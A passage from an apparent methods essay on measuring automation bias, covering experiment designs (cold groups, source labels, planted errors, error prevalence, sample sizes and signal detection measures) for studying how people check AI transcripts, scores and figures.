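If reading "Send the bill on Monday" changed what a checker hears, she may only repeat the mistake when she replays the recording. Telling her to disregard the software may not help either. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues told students to ignore the arrowheads, but the arrowheads still changed the lengths they reproduced. The checker needs evidence unaffected by the suggestion, such as her own judgement from before she read the line or the judgement of someone who hasn't seen it.

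If the line changed only her answer, asking her to write down exactly what she hears, rather than judge whether the line is acceptable, may reveal that she heard no "the". A penalty for approving wrong lines may also make her more willing to act on what she heard. But the penalties in the line experiments changed people's answers without changing what they saw, so a similar penalty might lead a checker to reject more right lines as well as more wrong ones, reducing undercorrection but increasing overcorrection.

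Inferring the cause of an error from its remedy is risky. If a checker stops writing "the" when she is paid for accuracy, she may never have heard it, or the payment may have made her listen more carefully. If she keeps writing it, she may really hear it, or she may still believe the software is more reliable than her ears.

### Where the comparison with listeners breaks down

No one in these perception experiments was checking an AI's work. Sohoglu and colleagues' listeners rated isolated words, and the people who heard ghost recordings had no proposed wording to approve. Applying the results to AI transcripts therefore requires an inference, and a larger one for other AI outputs.

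Someone checking an AI's work can run its code on a case where she knows the right result, recalculate a figure from the original data, or open the judgment that a legal claim cites. Reading the AI's answer first doesn't change the program's output or the text of the judgment. But a listener often has only the recording to check against, and it is just as unclear each time she plays it.

Unambiguous evidence helps only if the checker consults it and knows what to look for. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study had a drug reference available throughout, yet they often followed wrong alerts. Someone who trusts an AI's date calculation might test it only on dates outside leap years, get clear, correct results, and never discover that it fails in leap years. In such tasks, a suggestion is more likely to bias which evidence people seek and how much weight they give it than what they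 perceive.

Many tasks fall between these cases. A pathologist estimating the share of tumour cells in an image has to rely on her eyes much as a listener relies on her ears. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a cited judgment exists, but whether it supports the AI's claim may depend on an ambiguous passage, which she will read with the AI's interpretation in mind.

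## Choosing the comparison that isolates the AI's influence

A lawyer who accepts an AI's reading of an ambiguous judgment might have read it the same way by herself. Researchers can't observe the AI's influence on her directly, because she can't read the judgment for the first time both with and without the AI's reading. They have to infer that influence from a difference between conditions. The choice of conditions determines what the difference means, so two studies that both report "automation bias" can have measured quite different things.

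### A group that sees no suggestion

The most direct approach is to assign people at random either to check the AI's answer or to do the task without it. The second group gives cold judgements, made before seeing any suggestion. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in hearing, skill and patience, so if a particular wrong answer is more common in the group that saw it, seeing it caused the increase. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing study, the cases without alerts served this purpose.

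Comparing checkers with a cold group measures the effect of everything that changes when the AI's answer appears. The checker sees a particular wording, may believe that a machine produced it, and can approve a line instead of writing one, and the comparison can't separate these influences. For example, some of the difference may come from the format of the task, because an inattentive checker leaves the AI's line as it is, while an inattentive cold listener leaves a blank.

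People often leave words out when they transcribe unclear speech. In *Transcription in noise* (Harrington, 2026), 135 people transcribed short clips of speech mixed with noise, without any suggested wording. They got 84.4% of the words right in the least noisy clips, 69.2% in the middle ones and 49.4% in the noisiest. Most of their errors were missing words, and the share rose from 57% to 73% as the noise increased. An AI transcript would fill many of those gaps, some of them correctly, so it could raise total accuracy even if it led people to accept several wrong words. To detect the influence of one wrong word, researchers should count how many people in each group end up with that word.

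This comparison requires more participants and more time, because each person contributes to only one side of it and transcribing a noisy clip from scratch is slow.

### The same people before and after

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask each person twice, once before the suggestion and once after. Fraser and Kinoshita had their students listen to the breathing, see a phrase and listen again, and Rosbach and colleagues used the same design with pathologists' estimates. Each person is compared with herself, so differences in ability matter much less. Researchers can also see who changed their answer and whether the first answer was right, which they can't learn by comparing two groups.

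But people may change their answers simply because they judge a second time. A group that judges twice with no suggestion in between would show how often this happens, but many before-and-after studies don't include one.

A harder problem is that the first judgement can alter the second. Someone who has just typed one wording may defend it, and the AI will then influence her less than if she had seen its suggestion at the start. Or she may take the request to answer again as a hint that she was wrong. Either way, the study measures the AI's influence on people who have already committed to an answer, unlike most checkers at work.

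### Changing only the stated source

Another option is to show everyone the same output and change only the source label (an AI, a person or an unnamed source). *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used this design with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work already scored 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teacher could easily work out the fair score. Some teachers read that the 5 came from a colleague, and others read that it came from an AI grading system. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair score was 2. The teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away in either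 version.

| Goulas and colleagues: average distance from the fair score | Colleague's score | AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Score too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, based on a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for teachers' age, experience and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. The paper reports that a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two versions, but the evidence that the label has no effect on lenient scores is still weak.

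Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a news article about the experiment, describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction. But the experiment measured distance, and an average difference of 0.3 points could arise in several ways. One teacher in ten might have left the 5 alone instead of giving an 8, or nearly a third might have given a 7 instead of an 8. Only the first of these checking failures counts as undercorrection.

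Megalokonomou's explanation in the article for why harshness matters is that "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings of the grader give this some support, since the researchers estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores. But the teachers gave those ratings after choosing a score, so they might have been justifying their choice. The paper is also hard to follow on this point, because it describes the AI label as raising perceived ability in the harsh version but elsewhere reports that teachers rated the AI below the colleague in ability in both versions. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues caution that the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

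### What a label leaves out

The teachers' experiment had no group that graded the work without seeing a score. Suppose *b* is the average gap that teachers would have had on their own, *s* is the change from seeing a 5, and *h* and *a* are the further changes from crediting that 5 to a human colleague or to an AI. The average gap is then

colleague's score: *b* + *s* + *h*

AI's score: *b* + *s* + *a*

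and the difference between them is *a* − *h*. Both *b* and *s* have disappeared. The 1.38-point gap under the colleague's label might mean that the suggested 5 influenced teachers strongly, or that many of them would have given less than 8 anyway. Teachers' comments at the end mentioned learning difficulties and family circumstances, so some evidently grade on more than the number of correct answers. The label effect of 0.30 would be the same in either case. Goulas and colleagues accordingly say that their estimates capture "source-based deference".

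A label can have no effect even when the content has a large one. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, ran a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, the messages were equally persuasive whether people read that an AI or a human expert had written them, even though most participants believed the label. The messages still moved people's views of the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. Reading a political message is a different task from checking an answer, but in both cases comparing labels can miss the AI's influence. If teachers deferred far too much to AI and just as much to colleagues, the comparison would show no difference.

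The label design needs no cold group and costs little to run. Because everyone sees the same output, item difficulty and task format can't explain a difference between the labels. But the design usually involves deception, because the researchers have often chosen the output themselves instead of taking it from an AI or a colleague. It also depends on participants noticing and believing the label, so researchers need to ask them afterwards where they thought the output came from.

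### The same test result from an AI or a dipstick

A label can also change how reliable people think the output is. Teachers who trusted the AI's score more than a colleague's might have believed that AI graders make fewer mistakes, and the experiment gave them no accuracy record for either. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) dealt with this by telling people how accurate the source was.

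In one study, 372 Danish primary care physicians read six written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physicians first estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again. One group learned that the result came from a urine dipstick, a test these physicians use routinely. The other group learned that a hypothetical AI tool had predicted it from the patient's medical history and current dipstick result. Both groups read that the result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of patients without one.

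The dipstick result changed the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI's result changed them by 7.6 points (41%) less. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians largely ignored the tool, meaning they changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. Only 6.7% of the dipstick group did so.

From the stated accuracy, Huang and colleagues could also calculate how much each result should have changed a physician's estimate of the chance of infection. A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to a third. A physician who starts at 50% should therefore go up to 67% after a positive result or down to 25% after a negative one, so the negative result should change her estimate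 more. Physicians who saw the dipstick changed their estimates by about the right amount for both results. Those who saw the AI reacted too weakly, especially to negative results. Even the physicians who used the AI treated its positive and negative results as about equally informative. This affected treatment too, because physicians who saw a negative AI result were 15 percentage points less likely to withdraw a planned prescription than those who saw a negative dipstick.

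Huang and colleagues think that medical training explains the difference, because physicians learn that a negative dipstick helps rule out an infection but have no such rule for a new AI tool. If so, the comparison partly measures familiarity, since everyone in the study already knew the dipstick but was new to the AI. Comparing the AI with an equally unfamiliar laboratory test would help separate distrust of machines from caution about new tools.

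The sources also differed in what information they used. The physicians had already read about the patient's other illnesses and prescriptions when they made their first estimate, and the AI supposedly drew on the medical history as well. A physician who wanted to avoid counting the same facts twice had a reason to move less after the AI's result, even though the stated accuracy was identical. The second part of the experiment makes this explanation unlikely. Everyone then saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, and some physicians read on every screen that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. They should have moved about 7 points less than physicians who read that the two results were independent, but both groups moved by nearly the same amount.

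The Greek teachers gave an AI more weight than a colleague, at least when it was harsh, while the Danish physicians gave an AI less weight than a dipstick test. These results are compatible because a label comparison shows how people treat an AI relative to some other source, and a colleague is a very different source from a test that a physician has used for years. Radiologists also underweighted an AI's predictions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), and the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. A study of checkers therefore has to be able to detect too little reliance as well as too much.

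### Opposite suggestions for the same item

The suggested score was 5 in both the harsh and lenient versions of the teachers' experiment. The student's work changed between versions, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of opposite suggestions. The larger gaps in the lenient version might reflect teachers' reluctance to give anybody a 2, whatever score they see first.

A study with truly opposite suggestions would keep the work the same and change the score. If the work deserved a 5, half of the teachers might see a 3 and the other half a 7. Both groups would be checking a score on equally difficult work, so a difference in their final grades would have to come from the number they saw. The study wouldn't need a group that grades without seeing a score to show that the suggestion had an effect.

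A cold group, which grades without seeing a suggestion, is necessary to show how much each suggestion affected grades. If the two other groups' average grades end up two points apart, the suggested 3 may have lowered grades by two points while the suggested 7 had no effect, or each may have moved grades by one point. Part of the difference between the groups is also a reasonable response to the information in the suggestions. Huang and colleagues randomly assigned positive and negative results for the same patients, and two physicians who both began at 50% should have ended 42 points apart after seeing opposite results. Only a difference larger than the information warrants is evidence of excessive influence.

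For transcripts, it is hard to find two wordings that fit the sound equally well. Fraser and Kinoshita showed each group a different phrase first, but their phrases did not fit equally well. A study can instead compare a wrong wording with the right one. This requires more participants for each clip, but it also shows how much a correct suggestion helps.

### What people leave in automatic transcripts

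Several studies have looked at people correcting speech-recognition output, but few chose a comparison that isolates the software's influence. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)* to a House of Lords committee describes a University of York experiment in which participants had to find and correct the errors in an automatic transcript. They left many uncorrected. For example, when the software transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", only 40% of participants corrected it.

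That is an undercorrection rate of 60% for an error that turns a denial into an acknowledgement. Harrington discusses it as a case of priming, which is plausible, but she gives no figure for people who heard the line without a transcript. The two phrases sound alike, so some people might have made the same mistake without seeing the transcript.

The share of errors that people leave behind also varies widely with the task. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups of people corrected automatic captions together. They reduced the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 spoken, from 9.3% to 6.2%, so about two-thirds of the errors remained. Professional transcriptionists correcting dictated medical notes removed 95% of the errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical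 Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* counted 3,892 errors in the software's version of 75 discharge summaries, 195 after the transcriptionists had corrected them and 163 in the final signed notes. But neither figure measures how many of the remaining errors people would have made without the software's text.

Some studies do include transcription without a draft, mainly to see whether the draft saves time. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* reports that moderators of a voice-based forum in India wrote full transcripts about 18% faster with automatic drafts. In a small test for *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021), one transcriber received a poor automatic draft for 50 clips and none for another 50, and worked at the same speed either way. His corrections reduced the share of wrong characters in the draft from 27% to 17%,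 so more than half of the errors remained. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) cites earlier research in which people who corrected an automatic transcript were faster and more accurate than people who started from scratch. As with Skitka's flight aid, a better overall result doesn't show whether the draft also introduces errors that people wouldn't have made without it.

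The best comparison for isolating the AI's influence comes from *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish lessons. Bilingual transcribers corrected Zoom's automatic transcripts, and other annotators transcribed a small part of the audio without seeing any automatic text. The two sets of transcripts agreed closely, and the paper concludes that correcting Zoom's text introduced no systematic differences.

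This is evidence against a large effect, at least for careful transcribers who are told to mark unintelligible speech. It is weaker evidence against rare but serious mistakes. If the software's text led transcribers to accept five wrong words in every thousand, the two sets would still agree on about 99.5% of the words, and one of the five errors could be an "I know" that should have been a "no". Such errors may not be unusual. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, found that 32.4% of one system's word substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense in context. They expect checkers to have the most trouble with errors that make sense and also sound like the original.

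### Four groups for a noisy recording

None of these studies shows both how much a wrong line influences a checker and how much of that influence depends on the line coming from a machine. A single experiment could measure both. Suppose a caller says "We'll meet them at the station" over traffic noise, and the transcript has "We'll eat them at the station." The wrong version drops just one consonant, but it makes little sense, so very few people are likely to write it unprompted. Researchers play the clip to four randomly assigned groups and count how many people in each end up with "eat them". The percentages in the table are invented.

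| Group | What people see before they listen | Final answer has "eat them" |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | No transcript | 2% |
| Unnamed source | The wrong line | 30% |
| Person | The wrong line, credited to a human transcriber | 32% |
| AI | The wrong line, credited to speech-recognition software | 42% |

The effect of the suggestion is the difference between the unnamed-source group and the cold group, which is 28 percentage points. Automation bias is the difference between the AI group and the person group, which is 10 points. The difference between the AI group and the cold group, which is 40 points, is the overall effect of showing people an AI transcript with this error in it. The overall effect would matter most to an organisation deciding whether to give its staff such transcripts, but it would be a mistake to call all of it automation bias, because most of it occurs without any mention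 of a machine.

The 10-point difference is automation bias only if the groups have the same reason to trust the transcript. Everyone who sees a transcript should therefore read the same statement of its accuracy, for example that nine lines in ten are right, and that statement must be true of the lines in the experiment. Any extra weight people give the AI is then more than its reliability justifies. Even so, 10 points may underestimate automation bias in the full sense. If people trust both sources more than 90% accuracy warrants, the excess trust common to both cancels out, as it did in the teachers' experiment.

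People who use speech recognition know that it produces nonsense. Harrington mentions a system that turned "onion bhaji" into "Nicki Minaj". A checker may therefore dismiss an implausible line like "eat them" as a typical software error, but assume that a human transcriber would have written something so odd only after hearing it clearly. The AI group might then accept the line *less* often than the person group, even if the same checkers defer too much to software when its mistakes are plausible, so the experiment also needs some wrong lines that make sense.

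The group told that a person produced the transcript is a better comparison for the AI group than the unnamed-source group, because many people will now assume that any transcript came from software. If most of the unnamed-source group assumes this, its results will differ little from the AI group's, however much people defer to machines. Asking participants at the end who they think produced the transcript would show how serious the problem is.

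Two additions would bring in the other designs with little extra work. After the cold group has written its answers, half of its members could see the AI's line and listen again, while the other half listen again without it. This would give a before-and-after comparison with the control that Fraser and Kinoshita's study lacked. Some people in each of the other groups could also see the correct line, "We'll meet them at the station", for the same clip. Their answers would show whether the transcript helps people when it is right, and whether the AI label makes them more likely to reject a correct line.

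Comparing the labels requires the most participants. If the invented percentages were true and each person judged one clip, about 30 people per group would usually be enough to detect the 28-point effect of the suggestion. Detecting the 10-point difference between the AI and person groups with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 360 people per group. A study with 100 people per group could easily show that the wrong line influenced checkers but find no significant difference between the labels. That result wouldn't show that automation bias was absent, because the 95% interval around a 10-point difference would run from about −3 to 23 points.

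## Choosing the outputs, the planted errors and the checkers

The four-group experiment used one clip with one wrong line. A full study needs many planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers put into outputs to see who catches them. We learn little about real checking from these errors if they are unlike the AI's own mistakes, or if the people in the study are unlike the people who do the work.

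*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment that illustrates most of these choices. The researchers recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to check greenhouse gas figures against ten tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure for a given year and "scope" (a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity). The researchers told participants that the figure came from an AI and asked whether it was correct, but they had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

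They randomly varied three things:

- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether people who flagged a figure also had to type in the correct one
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task

The other seven tables came in random order, and their figures were the same for everyone, four wrong and three right. Only these seven counted towards the scores.

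### A task with a known right answer

Beck and colleagues used tables for which experts had already established the correct figures. Noisy recordings such as the Bain call seldom come with a correct transcript. To get one, researchers could add noise to clear speech, as Harrington did. They could also record callers beside a real road with a second microphone close to the mouth, transcribe the clear recording, and give checkers only the noisy one.

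The checkers also have to be able to work out the right answer. One table had a correct figure from a BlackBerry report, but participants needed to know two different methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise that it was correct. 79% of them overcorrected, probably because they didn't know the accounting rules. If this table was one of the three correct ones used to calculate the overcorrection rate, it alone added about 26 percentage points to that rate.

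A pilot test with listeners who haven't seen the software's transcript would identify such items. If almost none of these listeners can make out the right wording, a checker who accepts the software's wrong line may have had no better evidence.

### Errors that the AI really makes

Beck and colleagues based the wrong figures in their experiment on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. Some belonged to the wrong year or scope, some had mistyped or invented digits, and some broke the rules for which figures count.

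For transcripts, the simplest way to get realistic errors is to run speech-recognition software on the recordings and keep the lines it gets wrong. Each error should stay with its own clip. Software probably makes more mistakes where the noise is heavy, so an error moved to a clearer clip would be easier to catch. Each clip also needs a correct version of its line, as in the four-group experiment, so that right and wrong lines come with equally difficult audio.

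Planted omissions need extra care. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell when a medical note left out something from the consultation. The researchers listed the facts in each consultation and removed one from the note. When the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the models did about as well as guessing. People might do better, but researchers should still check whether the deleted information appears elsewhere in the output, because if it does, the deletion may hardly count as an error.

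The mix of planted errors matters as well as their realism, because people learn from a test what to look for. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and both were rare. The researchers then mixed in extra trials that always contained one of the two. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials but no better at finding the other. Similarly, a transcript study that plants only misspelt names might make people better at catching misspelt names but no better at noticing a missing "not".

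### How hard the errors are to catch

The share of errors that Beck and colleagues' participants caught depended heavily on the type of error:

| Beck and colleagues: type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong cell (another year or scope) | about 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

A participant could catch the first two types by comparing the figure with the table. To catch the third, she had to understand the rules, which were in the tutorial and at the bottom of each screen. The 31% may come largely from one table, since only two of the ten had very low accuracy and one of those was BlackBerry's.

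Experts' detection rates vary by type of error too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how often a second radiologist corrected an AI that had marked something harmless on a mammogram. The radiologists corrected 63% of these errors when the AI had marked large calcium deposits, 46% when it had marked tiny ones and 21% for benign masses. These percentages are approximate because the paper's text and table give different numbers of cases.

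An overall detection rate therefore depends as much on the choice of errors as on the checkers. If half of the errors in Beck and colleagues' task had been mistyped digits and half had broken the rules, participants would have caught about 57% of them. If there had been nine mistyped digits for every broken rule, they would have caught about 77%. A study should report the detection rate for each type of error separately. If it also combines the rates, it should weight them by how often the AI makes each type of error.

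Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group working without suggestions, so none of these rates shows how much of the undercorrection the AI's figures caused. They also had no group that saw the same figures credited to a person, so the effect of the AI label is unknown.

### How often errors appear

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, either four or seven of the ten figures were wrong, depending on the group. An AI that made that many mistakes would be of little use, and people may check differently when errors are rare.

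Most evidence on this comes from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

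A stricter criterion for flagging lines can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose a checker has a slight doubt about 60% of wrong lines and 10% of right ones. If half of the lines are wrong, a line she doubts is wrong 86% of the time. If only 2% are wrong, a line she doubts is wrong 11% of the time, so flagging every doubtful line would mean rejecting about eight right lines for each error caught. A checker who doesn't flag lines she only slightly doubts when errors are rare is therefore not necessarily showing automation bias, but she will miss more of the errors.

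In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven people missed slightly more, because a vote helps only when each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

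How often people see a target can affect how often they miss it, even when its true frequency stays the same. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling platform. Users labelled images of cells, 20% of which were cancerous, mixed with other images that had known answers and on which they received feedback. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancer, users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback. When half of the feedback images showed cancer, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A test in which half of the items are wrong could affect checkers in the same way, and so underestimate how much they undercorrect at work and overestimate how much they overcorrect.

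The evidence is less clear for people who get no feedback, as is often the case when checking AI outputs. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. They also describe recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rare targets caused little or no shift without feedback. A checker who never learns which errors she missed may not realise how rare errors are. Epping and colleagues' students also received no feedback during the main task, but the researchers had told them the share of cancerous cells, which may have been enough to cause a shift. A checker who has read that her software is 98% accurate has similar information.

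A high error rate can also make people want to use the AI less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams and people who had seen it fail on hard ones.

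In Beck and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, three early errors had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven figures. The researchers suggest that participants may already have had firm views about AI, or may have checked each figure afresh. Another possibility is that many of them missed the early errors and so had no new reason to distrust the AI. Anthis and colleagues showed people each result and a summary of the failures, but Beck and colleagues describe no such feedback.

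The problem may grow as AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human review, argues that errors become rarer and so easier to miss as accuracy rises, which could make accurate output more expensive to check. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI gets better. These arguments are theoretical, but they fit the search experiments.

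Researchers who can't use a realistic error rate can at least measure how much the rate matters. They might put the same ten wrong lines among 10 right lines for one group, 90 for another and 490 for a third. If people catch 80% of the errors in the first group and 65% in the second, the 80% figure doesn't apply to work in which errors are rare. If the first two groups do about equally well, a test with many errors is easier to defend, though the result still has to hold in the 490-line group.

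### Where the errors appear

The position of an error may also affect whether people catch it. Beck and colleagues' participants averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may simply have become faster with practice, but an error at the start of a session may still get more attention than one near the end.

Researchers usually give each person the outputs in a different random order, so that no error always comes early. They also need to save each order to test whether people miss more errors as the task goes on. Beck and colleagues randomised the seven scored tables, but their software did not record the order, so they couldn't test this. With only ten tables, the task was probably too short to show much fatigue anyway.

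### The effort needed to flag an error

Half of the participants could flag a figure with one click, while the others also had to find and type the correct value. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues report that the extra step "reduced human engagement" and led people to accept more wrong figures. In the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) left out engagement but kept the finding that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

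That finding is accurate but incomplete. People who had to type a correction also rejected fewer *correct* figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.028), but the researchers' regression model found no change in accuracy. Neither analysis found that the extra work made people less accurate overall.

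With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy could rise by two points only if overcorrection fell by about five points or more. If undercorrection rose by three points, for example, overcorrection must have fallen by nearly nine. This looks more like a stricter criterion for flagging than like a loss of interest. Some people may also have discovered that the AI's figure was correct when they had to look up the right value.

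The extra step could still be harmful. In many jobs, accepting an error is far worse than making an unnecessary correction, so an organisation might prefer the one-click version despite its lower accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them.

In the transcript study, flagging a line should take as much effort as in the real job, where the checker usually has to type a new line. But accepting a line takes only a click, so someone who hears "meet" might leave "eat" to save time. To measure how much of the undercorrection comes from saving effort, researchers could ask some participants to type every line, including those they accept. If undercorrection falls sharply, many of the other participants had probably noticed errors they didn't bother to fix, though typing every line may also make people listen more carefully.

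### Who does the checking

Beck and colleagues gave about 1,230 participants a six-question survey on their attitudes to AI. They waited a week before inviting these participants to check the tables, so that the survey would be less likely to affect their checking. The other participants never took the survey. Among those who did, people with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

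The researchers call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But they didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics, such as a habit of double-checking, may explain the difference. The regression controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, which rules out only some of the other explanations.

The sceptics' higher accuracy also depends on how many figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches five percentage points more of the wrong figures than an enthusiast does, but also rejects five points more of the right ones. She is 0.7 points more accurate overall when four figures in seven are wrong, but 4.8 points less accurate when only 2% are wrong, because nearly all the figures are then right and she rejects more of those. Beck and colleagues' result is therefore not a good reason to hire sceptics for work in which the AI is usually right,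 unless missed errors do much more harm than false alarms.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small and only the top 10% could win it, so it may not have motivated many people. Or they may already have been doing their best, in which case no bonus would have helped those who didn't know the accounting rules.

Online workers are a reasonable choice if the study is about online workers. For police or medical transcripts, researchers should test the people who do that job, because professionals know the vocabulary and face consequences for mistakes. They can still err, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how rare targets affected them. If there aren't enough professionals for the whole experiment, a smaller group could check the same lines to show whether the other participants' results apply to professionals.

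### How many people and how many errors

Suppose people catch 70% of planted errors when they believe a person made the transcript, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 60% under an AI label. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the number of independent judgements of wrong lines needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

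If each person judges one wrong line, that means about 353 people per group. Giving each person ten wrong lines reduces the number of people, but not to 35, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. A careful listener catches most of her ten errors, and a careless one misses most of his. The design effect measures how much this increases the number of judgements required. For *m* errors per person and a within-person correlation of *r*, it is

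1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With ten errors per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so each group needs about 671 judgements, or 67 people. Adding more errors per person helps less and less. With 50 each, a group still needs about 42 people, and at this correlation no number of errors can reduce that below about 35. Beck and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.25, based on earlier annotations of similar tables. People may differ more in how well they hear speech in noise, so a transcript study should estimate the correlation from a pilot.

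Realistic error rates make this expensive. To meet ten errors, a person has to check 20 lines if half of them are wrong, but 500 if 2% are wrong. At 48 seconds a line, the average Beck and colleagues' participants spent on their later tables, checking 500 lines would take nearly seven hours, and a group of 67 people would check 33,500 lines. Giving each person 50 lines with one error requires 353 people per group but only 17,650 lines, and each session lasts about 40 minutes. This is cheaper if recruiting the extra people costs less than paying for the checking time saved, but it can't show how well people check after several hours.

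The calculation also treats the planted errors as the only ones of interest. Beck and colleagues had thousands of participants but only four wrong figures that counted, and detection varied from 31% to 82% by type. More participants would have made the result for those four figures more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether it holds for others. A transcript study should therefore draw each person's ten errors from a much larger set, perhaps 100 wrong lines from different speakers and recordings, and its analysis should allow for differences between lines as well as between people. If the label's effect varies a lot from line to line, even 67 people per group will be too few.

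## Calculating the size of the bias

Suppose the transcript study has finished, and the researchers compare people who believed that a human transcriber had typed the lines with people who believed that speech-recognition software had. The results are invented:

| Stated source | Wrong lines flagged | Right lines flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcriber | 70% | 10% |
| Speech-recognition software | 55% | 5% |

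With the AI label, undercorrection rises from 30% to 45%, and overcorrection falls from 10% to 5%. People who saw the label may have been worse at telling wrong lines from right ones, or may only have wanted more evidence before flagging a line.

Total accuracy can't separate these explanations, and it may completely hide the difference. If a quarter of the lines were wrong, both groups would have decided correctly on exactly 85% of all lines. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also argues that people using two different AI decision aids can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, because they apply different thresholds to the evidence.

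### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory can separate the two explanations. The checker forms an impression of how badly each line's words fit the sound. Wrong lines fit worse on average, but her impressions vary, so some right lines seem worse to her than some wrong ones. She flags a line when the misfit seems bad enough to pass her cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between her average impressions of wrong and right lines, and the criterion is the position of her cut-off.

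Researchers can estimate both from two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong lines that people flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right lines that they flag. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. It gives 0 for 50% and −1.28 for 10%, and Excel has it as NORMSINV. For the invented results:

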